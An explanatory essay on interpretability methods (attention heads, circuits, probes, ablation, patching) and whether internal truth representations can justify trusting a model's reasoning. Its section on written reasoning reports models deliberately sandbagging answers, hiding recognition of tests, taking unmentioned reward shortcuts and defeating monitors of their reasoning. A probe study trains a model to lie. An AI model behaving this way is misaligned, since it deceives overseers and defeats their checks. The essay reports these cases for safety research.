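# Internal truth values in language models: what they say about trusting a model's reasoning, and how far attention-head findings carry over to other tasks

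## Attention heads, circuits and synthetic benchmarks

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word or word fragment. The surrounding software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers, which training adjusts until the model predicts well. Because no programmer writes the rules behind the predictions, people have to work out afterwards what the numbers compute. The field of mechanistic interpretability attempts this by examining a model's internal computations as well as its output.

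Several groups report that a language model's internal activity differs systematically between true and false statements. Here "true" may mean true of the world, true given a set of premises, or correct as a step in the model's own reasoning. If the model relies on that difference when it reasons, measuring it could help people decide whether to trust a conclusion. Some of the most specific evidence concerns attention heads, small components that number in the thousands in a large model. Most of this evidence comes from short artificial prompts.

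### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's chat assistants. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the odd example of the name "Ralph", which is one token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" without one.

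The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may be hundreds long in a small model and tens of thousands long in a large one. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron), and each block takes the current vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result back. This running vector, one per token position, is the residual stream. Because the blocks only ever add, the stream after layer ℓ is a plain sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as

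$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the vector for the original token and a rescaling step has dropped out for simplicity. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities.

Researchers can study single components largely because the final vector is a sum of separate contributions, so it makes sense to ask how much a particular block added. Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. What one layer writes stays there for later layers to read unless a component cancels it by writing its negative.

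An MLP block handles each position separately, so it cannot move information from one token to another. It expands the vector into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to its original size. Researchers often associate MLP blocks with retrieving facts. These blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but Elhage and colleagues left them out of the toy models they analysed because they had had much less success understanding them. Much of the later work on attention heads also leaves them out, so an account based on heads alone usually covers only part of the computation.

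### One prompt through one head

Moving information between positions is the work of attention. An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel, each adding its own output to the stream. At every position, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices and so obtains three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query at the current position, compared with the keys at this and all earlier positions, fixes how much weight each position gets. The values are what the head then copies. In symbols, the weight from position $t$ to position $s$ is

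$$a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query vector. The head's output at $t$ is the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_s a_{t,s} v_s$, multiplied by a fourth matrix that maps it back to the size of the stream.

Suppose the prompt "The cat sat. The cat" splits into six tokens, counting the full stop. To predict what follows the second "cat", the head matches the query at that position against a key for each of the six tokens. Suppose the scaled match is 4 for "sat" and 0 for everything else. The exponential of 4 is about 54.6 and the exponential of 0 is 1, so "sat" receives 54.6/59.6, or about 0.92, of the weight, and the other five tokens get less than 0.02 each. The output is then almost entirely the value vector from "sat". Adding this output to the stream at the last position can raise the logit for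 "sat", which makes the model more likely to write "The cat sat" again.

Separate matrices determine where an attention head attends and what it copies. Elhage and colleagues found that this causes a small defect in one-layer models. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The query at "in" or "at" affects only how strongly the head attends to "keep", and what "keep" then contributes to the prediction is the same in both cases.

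A large attention weight does not necessarily mean that a head has moved much information. Elhage and colleagues observed heads that attend mostly to a default token when nothing in the text matches, and the value vector at such a token is small. Singh (2026) also warns, in the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal*, that attention patterns do not reliably reveal which algorithm a model implements.

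Researchers refer to attention heads by number. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, and wrote 9.6 for head 6 of layer 9. By the same convention, 14.18 is head 18 of layer 14. Their count starts from zero (one of their heads is 10.0), so their layer 9 is the tenth layer. A label identifies a head only within one trained model, so head 9.6 of a different model is an unrelated component. Heads in newer models are also less separate than these labels suggest. In Llama 3, for example, groups of heads share keys and values.

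### The induction head and the idea of a circuit

The head in the cat example is an induction head, the best-understood kind of attention head in language models. If token A appeared earlier, followed by B, and A has just appeared again, the head makes B more likely.

The worked example did not explain why the query from the second "cat" matches the key at "sat" rather than the key at the earlier "cat". Elhage and colleagues found that the match depends on a second head in an earlier layer, which attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. By the time the induction head runs, the stream at "sat" contains information about the "cat" that preceded it. The key at "sat" includes this information, so the query from the new "cat" matches it. This takes two layers, so models with only one do not develop induction heads.

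Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined the induction head by what it does on a sequence of random tokens that then repeats. Random tokens matter here because ordinary knowledge of which word tends to follow which is no help with them. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), the test sequence has $N = 1000$ tokens followed by the same 1000 again, and a head's induction score is

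$$\text{score} = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

Position $N+1$ holds the first token of the second copy, and position 2 holds the token that followed it in the first copy. The score is the average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed the same token in the first. It measures where the head attends, but not whether the head then copies, which is the other half of the behaviour. The score is continuous, so counting induction heads requires a threshold. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) uses 0.3, and by that measure ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters have 13 to 15 induction heads on sequences of 128 tokens.

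Researchers understand how induction heads work in small models better than how much they contribute in large ones. Olsson and colleagues proposed that these heads might account for most of a model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt, but rated their own evidence for large models as mainly correlational. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) later compared the effects of disabling induction heads and function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task. Disabling induction heads did more to reduce the improvement in prediction that comes with a longer text. Disabling function-vector heads did more harm on tasks that the prompt demonstrates through a few worked examples. Induction heads are named for their behaviour on one test, and they can serve another purpose in another setting. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found induction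 heads whose output mainly signalled that a name had already occurred.

The earlier head, the induction head and the connection between them form a small circuit. Wang and colleagues treat the model's computation as a graph, with components as nodes and the interactions between them as edges, and define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. An edge between two heads means that the later one reads something the earlier one wrote to the residual stream. Researchers test whether a proposed subgraph is responsible for the behaviour by experiment, chiefly by measuring circuit faithfulness, which is how much of the behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is disabled.

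Every circuit for a task is defined at a chosen level of detail, with some components left running in the background. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, treat a whole head or a whole MLP block as a node. Wang and colleagues use a finer unit, a head at a particular token position. Their best-known circuit contains 26 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small but only 1.1% of the pairs of head and position. Their circuit analysis left the MLP blocks running, although the model could no longer do the task when they removed every MLP block after the first.

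### Why researchers build artificial tasks

The task behind that circuit is typical of the field. The model receives "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues wrote 15 templates for such sentences and had a program fill them with random names, places and objects, each one token long. A synthetic benchmark is a set of test items made in this way.

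One advantage of templates is that researchers can vary each feature on its own. In natural text, the right name might also be the more common one, or the one nearest the end of the sentence, and a head that responds to frequency or position would look as if it responded to grammar. Makou and colleagues remove meaning altogether. Their model is given "A B C D … A B C" and must produce "D", so only copying can explain success.

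Templates also make it easy to build matched pairs, two prompts that differ in a single fact. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model has to complete with two digits. The matching prompt replaces 1741 with 1701, so almost any ending makes sense, whereas the original needs one above 41. The prompts are otherwise identical, so any difference inside the model between the two runs must come from that year. Many interventions, experiments that change an internal state during a run, depend on such pairs. The two prompts usually also have to be the same length. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, enforces this because some of its methods subtract the internal activity of one run from that of the other, position by position.

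The answer in the task with the two names is also a single token, so it can be scored with a number at one position. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives this as a reason for choosing the task. The usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name was more probable than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but its average probability was only 49%, because the model also gave weight to words that were neither name. So a model can score almost perfectly on a comparison between two chosen tokens and still quite often write something else.

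This control removes most of the variation found in ordinary text. Haklay and colleagues point out that realistic datasets are much less uniform than templates and that their examples vary in length, so the fifth token of one sentence need not correspond to the fifth token of the next. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) put the same task into different templates, and the critical circuits it identified differed from template to template. The one-token answer may be the most limiting simplification for anyone interested in reasoning. Most methods for finding circuits trace the computation behind one specific token, as Barez and colleagues note, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens, such as the reasoning a model writes before its answer, remains hard to analyse.

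### AUROC

Much of the evidence about truth values comes as scores. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activity, may for instance give each statement a number that should be higher when the statement is true. The standard way to grade these scores is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case, here a true statement, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

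Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the score carries information, but false statements tend to score higher than true ones.

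AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show where to set the cut-off between "true" and "false". If every score in a new dataset were 0.5 higher, the AUROC would stay the same, but a cut-off chosen on the old data would label all five statements true. AUROC also doesn't depend on how common each kind of case is. Suppose a respectable detector of wrong answers flags 90% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. If one answer in a hundred is wrong, then among 1,000 answers it flags 9 wrong ones and 99 right ones, so 11 of every 12 flags are false alarms.

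## The argument from internal truth values to trust in a model's reasoning

Suppose a model answers a tax question by writing twenty plausible lines of reasoning and then concluding that a payment is deductible. The person who asked doesn't know enough tax law to check them. If some internal state of the model differed between true and false statements, and at line fourteen it looked the way it does for false ones, that person would have a reason to get a second opinion. The argument behind this hope has four premises:

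1. Some internal state of the model differs systematically between true and false statements.
2. The model uses that state in reaching its answer.
3. The same state does the same work in the reasoning people care about, and not just in the test items where researchers found it.
4. Reading the state gives information that the model's written reasoning does not.

If all four premises hold, reading the state gives grounds to trust or distrust the model's conclusion. A state as described in premise 1 is a truth-value representation. Written reasoning is also called chain of thought.

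### What goes wrong if a premise is false

A probe can't detect truth if no internal state differs between true and false statements. The more likely problem is that a state differs between them for a reason other than truth. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that anyone testing for truth has to use settled, unambiguous claims. On such claims, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by scientists. A probe that had picked up scientific acceptance would pass any test made of textbook facts, but it would go wrong wherever scientists are mistaken, and users have no other warning in those cases.

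Suppose instead that the state tracks truth but the model doesn't use it. Reading the state then can't explain why the model gave its answer, though the reading may be accurate and may even predict the model's behavior rather well. Such a reading can still be useful. A probe that predicts errors in written solutions, for example, needs only a good record on similar solutions, whatever the model itself relies on. A weaker version of the argument therefore drops the premise that the model uses the state and relies only on the probe's track record.

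The weaker version needs a track record of answers that somebody has already checked, and further training could break the correlation without any visible sign. We also learn little from it about why the model reached its conclusion, which is sometimes exactly what we need to know. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job candidates, recommends whom to hire and justifies its choices. The model might rely on race or gender while giving quite different reasons. To rule this out, an employer needs to know which internal states influenced the recommendation, and finding a state that merely correlates with good recommendations isn't enough.

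If the state functions differently in real reasoning than in test items, the original findings still hold for the test items but don't support trusting the model's real reasoning. The user gets no warning of this, because a probe returns a score whether the input is a tax question or a list of capital cities.

The premise about extra information compares the reading with what the user already has. A reading could be accurate and still be worthless to someone who has read the model's text, if the text already contains the same doubts. Write $C$ for "the conclusion is correct", $W$ for the written reasoning and $R$ for the internal reading. The premise requires that, for at least some readings,

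$$P(C \mid W, R) \neq P(C \mid W)$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model writes 1,000 solutions whose reasoning looks flawless, and 900 of them are right. In 60 of the 100 wrong solutions and 45 of the 900 right ones, the model's internal state at some step looks like its state for a false statement. This warning sign raises the chance of an error from 10% to 60/105, or about 57%, which is a strong reason to check the solution again. Of the 895 solutions without the sign, 40 (about 4.5%) are still wrong.

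Even if all four premises hold, a model can be wrong with no internal sign of it. If its training text contained a tax rule that has since changed, the model may well represent the old rule as true, and an accurate reading of its internal truth value would then mark the outdated rule as true.

### Five things "true" can mean

Premise 1 doesn't specify what the statements are true *of*. This hardly matters for most test items, because a sentence such as "Paris is in France" is true in every sense anyone might mean. It matters a great deal for an argument such as "All birds fly; penguins are birds; so penguins fly." The argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are, but its first premise and its conclusion are both false.

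When the model reaches "penguins fly", its internal state should resemble the state for a false statement if it tracks what is true of the world, and the state for a true statement if it tracks what follows from the premises. These predictions are reversed for an invalid argument with a true conclusion, such as "all birds have feathers; penguins have feathers; so penguins are birds". Researchers can use items of both kinds to test which of the two the state tracks.

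A third sense is being a correct step in the model's own reasoning. Such a step can be false about the world, like the second sentence of this proof by contradiction: "Suppose all birds fly. Then penguins fly. They don't, so not all birds fly." A step can also follow from the premises without being correct in this sense. If someone asks whether penguins can fly and the model itself introduces the premise "all birds fly", then "penguins fly" follows, but the reasoning already went wrong at the premise.

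The state might instead track what the model would assert, which depends on the question. A model completing a logic exercise should write that penguins fly, but the same model should deny it when a child asks about penguins. Such a state might be little more than an early form of the answer. Reading it would then add almost nothing to reading the answer, and the premise that it provides extra information would be false.

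Finally, the state might track what the user expects. A teacher who sets the syllogism as an exercise expects "yes", and a zoologist asking about penguins expects "no". Herrmann and Levinstein say that the later stages of training, in which people rate a model's responses, make models better at telling users what they want to hear. A representation of the expected answer would clearly be useful to a model trained that way. Mistaking it for a representation of truth would be worse than not reading the model's internal state at all, because the reading would be most reassuring when the model was agreeing with a user's error.

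The relevant sense of "true" depends on the task. Someone checking a derivation wants to know whether each step is correct, whereas the person with the tax question wants to know what is true of the world. All four premises must use the same sense. Suppose researchers show that a state tracks what follows from the premises of a puzzle, and someone then uses it to check a model's summary of a forged contract. The conclusions may follow from the contract, so a reading of "true" would be correct in the researchers' sense but would badly mislead a user who wants to know what is true of the world.

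### Standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein give the most developed account of what such a state would require. They define an internal representation of truth as a mechanism by which a model tags a sentence as true or false, possibly with a level of confidence, and uses the tag to compute its output. They propose four standards for calling a representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any language model meets them.

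Accuracy means the readings should mostly be right when the model can be expected to know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that the model's beliefs be reasonable given its training text, since a model trained on falsehoods could be reasonable and wrong. They rejected this because reasonableness is harder to test and because true beliefs explain a model's successes better than merely reasonable ones. Their standard is therefore truth about the world. Meeting it supports premise 1, but only weakly on its own. In earlier work, they re-examined probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on sentences such as "Penguins can fly", none of which contained a negation. On a dataset of common facts, adding sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly" cut the probes' accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would give.

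A coherent representation would have passed that test. Coherence requires readings to be roughly consistent, so that a high reading for a sentence goes with a low one for its negation, and rephrasing a sentence doesn't change its reading. The same method should also work on compounds such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but it must be one or the other. Coherence helps with premise 1 by ruling out states that track the wording of a sentence. It doesn't rule out every alternative, since a state that tracks "most Westerners believe this" can behave almost as consistently as one that tracks "this is true". The penguin argument complicates the test, because a state that marks "penguins fly" as true inside the syllogism and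 false outside it looks incoherent as a belief about the world, but is correct if it tracks what follows from the premises.

Use corresponds to premise 2. The representation should guide what the model outputs, and a probe cannot establish this, because a probe only reads.

Uniformity is the closest match for premise 3, but it requires less. It requires the same method of reading the state to work for the locations of cities, the sizes of numbers and any other subject. If the model stored truth along one direction in its activation space but reversed that direction for some subjects, Herrmann and Levinstein would count this as a failure. Whether such truth directions hold across subjects is an empirical question with its own literature. Premise 3 also requires the model to use the state in the same way everywhere. A probe might read truth equally well from a one-line statement and from the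 middle of a long solution, even if the model relied on the state only for the one-line statement.

None of the standards corresponds to premise 4, because they all concern the state and the model's use of it. Premise 4 depends on how much the model's text already reveals, which varies between models and can change during training.

### What written reasoning leaves out

The evidence from 2025 is mixed. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a study of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. The models' reasoning was full of oddly used words such as "marinade" and "overshadow", which made it hard to interpret. In one case a model listed ten correct answers in its reasoning, then submitted only five and deliberately made two of them wrong. This example counts for written reasoning as much as against it, because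 the text revealed what the model had done. When the researchers removed remarks about being tested from the reasoning, covert misbehaviour became more frequent, and when they added such remarks, it became rarer. The text therefore affected how those models behaved, even if it was not a full account.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), from Anthropic, provides a clearer case of omission. The researchers trained two copies of a model together, one to turn an internal vector into a written description and the other to rebuild the vector from that description alone. A more accurate rebuilt vector means the description carried more of the original information. The researchers applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, the model was given information that an engineer who planned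 to shut it down was having an affair. It declined to blackmail him and gave ethical reasons. Its reasoning didn't mention that the situation might be staged, but the descriptions of its internal activity included the phrase "safety evaluation context". The Decoder reports that in ten of 16 evaluations, the method detected recognition of a test more than 5% of the time, while the model's written reasoning hardly ever mentioned it in most of them.

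The training rewards rebuilding the vector, not explaining it faithfully, so a fluent description could still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods. Their result is the most direct support here for premise 4, although it concerns how the model represented its situation, not whether it represented a particular statement as true.

Training can also make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of scoring well on a task without doing what it was meant to require) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with shortcuts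 became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the vocabulary would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the signs of them, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

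This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, remarks about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. For the argument about truth values, the run establishes only half of what premise 4 needs. It shows that the written reasoning left something out, but the signs that exposed the growing problem were in the solutions, and the run does not show whether an internal reading would have caught the shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention.

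Google still regards monitoring of written reasoning as one of its most effective techniques. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the company avoids training directly against its monitors so that the reasoning stays informative. According to the same post, Argon can often defeat such monitoring, but doing so makes it perform worse on hard tasks. If that holds generally, written reasoning will remain most useful on problems too hard for a model to solve without writing things down.

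That range of problems may be shrinking. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey treats this as a reason to quickly develop methods that inspect internal activity directly. Anthropic already runs monitors that rely on translating internal activity into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

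Lindsey's update also says that Anthropic's interpretability team, which used to concentrate on decomposing models into components and explaining how these interact, now gives priority to work that could help safety within 6 to 18 months. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains a similar shift that Google DeepMind's team had announced a year earlier. Evidence about individual attention heads belongs to the older programme. The weaker argument from track record is enough for a working monitor, but a claim that particular heads compute truth values and that the model depends on them needs the full argument, including the premise about use.

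### Checking from outside

There is a good case that internal readings are unnecessary. People trust calculators without inspecting the circuits, and for some of the hardest reasoning models now do, an outside check is better than any internal reading could be. Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. thezvi notes in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. No one needs to know whether the model represented line 50,000 as true, because the checker accepts or rejects each line. Tests of a program offer a weaker guarantee of the same kind, since they cover only the inputs somebody thought to try.

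Herrmann and Levinstein accept that trusting a system does not always require looking inside it. They give the example of a system that reliably reports how uncertain it is, and also mention efforts to build systems that do not deceive. They pursue internal measurement anyway because companies keep developing models that have neither property.

A model's general conduct is harder to check from outside than a single answer. In *How we measure alignment* (December 2026), OpenAI concedes that nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet, and that models increasingly recognise tests. In one mildly encouraging result, models that often reasoned about what a test was meant to check respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Models that scored better on the test also tended to behave better in real use, so the scores helped to compare models even though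 they were inaccurate estimates of how often models would misbehave.

The case for internal readings is therefore strongest where no proof checker applies and nobody can easily verify the answer, as with the hiring recommendation or a contested question in economics. Readings are also hardest to validate in these cases. To show that a state tracks truth about the world, researchers need statements whose truth they already know, so Herrmann and Levinstein exclude "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" and "humans have free will" from usable test sets. Reading a model's view of such a claim therefore requires a method tested on easier ones. The argument then depends mostly on premise 3, that the same state plays the same role in both cases.

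## Telling a representation the model uses from one it merely contains

Researchers can test premise 1, that some internal state differs between true and false statements, by reading the model's activity. To test premise 2, that the model uses this state to reach its answer, they have to change the state during a run and see what happens to the output.

### Training a linear probe

To train a probe for truth about the world, a researcher might run the model on 2,000 statements labelled true or false. From each run the researcher records one vector, usually the residual stream at the last token after a chosen layer. The probe consists of a weight for each entry of that vector, plus a constant. Its score for a statement with vector $a$ is

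$$s = w \cdot a + b$$

An optimiser adjusts $w$ and $b$ until true statements score high and false ones score low, and the researcher then checks the scores on statements left out of training. The weights $w$ define a direction in activation space, and the score depends only on how far the activation vector extends along it.

This procedure doesn't involve the layers after the chosen one, so deleting them wouldn't change the probe. A perfect score therefore shows that the information is decodable at that point, meaning that a weighted sum can extract it. It doesn't show whether any later component uses it.

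A probe can also succeed by reading something that only coincides with truth in its training data. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which the two coincide exactly. The system prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user then identifies as an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite, where "true" means true according to the prompt.

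With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies receives the same labels whether the researcher intends it to detect the truth or the prescribed answer. With rivals, the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game well until it lied to rivals in every test conversation. At the final layer, the probe trained on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same vectors, so the information was still there, though anyone who took the ally-trained probe for a truth probe might conclude that the model had learned to hide or discard it. The probes trained on both kinds had about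 twice as many training examples, and since the prompt states the truth, they may simply read a retained copy of it.

Testing on more conversations with allies would not have exposed the problem. In one comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes classified every held-out ally conversation correctly, but on the same rival conversations one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. The remedy is to train and test on cases where truth and the prescribed answer differ. In practice, this requires labelled examples of the model lying, which people may not have if they are monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught lying.

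### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution and so tests whether the model needs it. For an attention head, researchers replace the output with zero, with its average over many prompts, or with its output on a random other prompt. For a single direction $v$ of length 1 in the residual stream $h$, they subtract the part of the stream that lies along it:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

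If the model then stops giving the right answer, the answer depended on what they removed, or on something that the removal disturbed.

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, applied this to Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English. They planted falsehoods in questions and examined 25 cases where the model went along with the falsehood although its internal activity still contained the true answer. Removing a direction associated with the false word restored the correct answer in 11 of the 25 cases. They also trained a linear truth probe that reached 77% accuracy, but removing the probe's direction restored no correct answers.

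Davide and Collovà conclude that a decodable direction need not control what the model writes. This is right in general, but their test of the probe is weak evidence for it. If the model did rely on a truth direction, removing that direction should make correct answers rarer, so it is unsurprising that removing it did not restore them.

When removing a component changes nothing, the result is especially hard to interpret, because other components can compensate for the missing one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes models in which ablating one attention layer caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and could teach it such redundancy.

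*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how much later components compensate when a single head is removed, using Pythia-1B and a million tokens of text. It compared what a head adds directly to a token's logit with how far that logit falls when the head is removed. If a head adds 2 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.5, later components have made up the other 1.5. Many heads in later layers had such backup, though it was imperfect and left a small but noticeable drop. A small drop after ablating a head therefore doesn't show that the head does little in normal operation.

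The removal can also be incomplete. When Jayabahu removed the truth probe's direction, the model's behaviour stayed the same, but a new probe trained on what remained still recovered the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000. At layer 24, removing eight directions lowered this only to 0.997. The unchanged behaviour therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the bit. Training a new probe after an ablation takes little compute, and without this check, unchanged behaviour is almost no evidence of whether the model uses a representation.

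### Activation patching in both directions

Activation patching replaces a state with the one from another run instead of deleting it. In an example from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), a researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores one component's output. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's output with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

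As an invented example about truth, take the clean prompt "Paris is in France. True or false?" and the corrupted prompt "Paris is in Spain. True or false?" The measure is the probability of "true", the right answer to the clean prompt, minus the probability of "false". Suppose it is 0.8 on the clean run and −0.6 on the corrupted run. Copying one head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run raises it to 0.5. The share of the gap that the patch recovers is

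$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{0.5 + 0.6}{0.8 + 0.6} \approx 79\%$$

This tests sufficiency. With everything else as in the corrupted run, the head's clean output is enough to restore most of the clean answer.

Patching in the other direction, by copying the head's corrupted output into the clean run, tests whether the head is necessary. If the measure falls only from 0.8 to 0.6, the patch has removed 0.2/1.4, or about 14%, of the gap. The two results are compatible, because if two heads deliver the same information and either is enough, restoring one brings the answer back while corrupting one does little harm. If a later component needs input from both heads, restoring one has no effect and corrupting one destroys the answer. Patching in only one direction will therefore miss the heads in one of these two arrangements.

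How informative a recovery percentage is also depends on how much of the model is patched. Everything after a layer depends on the input only through that layer's residual stream, so copying the stream at every position always recovers 100% and is uninformative. Recovering 79% by patching a single head is informative because that result isn't guaranteed.

The choice of prompts also limits the conclusion. The two prompts about Paris differ in the country they name as well as in truth value, so a head that carried only the word "France" could produce the same 79%. A better test would take the clean state from an unrelated true statement, such as "Rome is in Italy". If that also changes the answer about Paris and Spain to "true", the head is more likely to carry a truth value than a place name.

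### The subspace illusion

A component's output may serve several purposes at once, so researchers often patch only the part that lies along one direction. They can find this direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces the desired output. Unlike probe training, DAS optimises the effect of an intervention, but Makelov and colleagues showed how it can still fail to find a direction the model uses.

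Makelov and colleagues start with a network that has three hidden units and copies its input. For an input $x$, the units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first also varies with the input, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant.

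Now suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along a direction that mixes the first two units equally. The difference in the first unit also changes the second, so the hidden values go from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would if the patch had found where the network stores its input, but the patch has activated a pathway that the network never uses.

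Makelov and colleagues then found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the task with the two names, while looking for where the model stores the order of the names. On their scale, 0% means that a patch has no effect and 100% means that it removes the model's average preference for the right name. Patching all the activity in the MLP block of layer 8 gave −8%, so the block seemed irrelevant, but patching a single direction within it, found by DAS, gave 46.7%. When they removed the part of that direction that cannot reach the output, the effect fell to 13.5%. The same step reduced the effect of a direction in the residual stream only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

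*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that this test also rejects good explanations. In the toy network, the third unit is clearly the right answer, and patching its value from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of 5. But part of its direction cannot affect the output, and patching along the rest alone gives 1.8, a fifth of the full effect. Wu and colleagues regard such directions as a normal feature of distributed representations, because there is no reason to expect a network's natural activity to avoid directions that later layers ignore.

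They also doubted the evidence from GPT-2, where the direction in the MLP block changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. They read this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so one can be important without changing the prediction by itself.

The objection to the test is sound, but it doesn't explain why one direction had a large effect when the whole block had almost none. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers an explanation by proving that, for changes small enough to treat as linear, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. Here, the rest of the MLP block's activity would have to contribute about −55%, which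 patching the direction alone leaves out.

Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute such excesses largely to how researchers train the directions. The usual DAS objective keeps rewarding a larger effect, so training selects parts that the rest of the state normally suppresses. On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a DAS direction in the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole state did. Across their experiments, most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the objective, to target the effect the network itself produces. They recommend comparing every learned direction with a patch of the whole state, which requires no training.

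### States the model never produces

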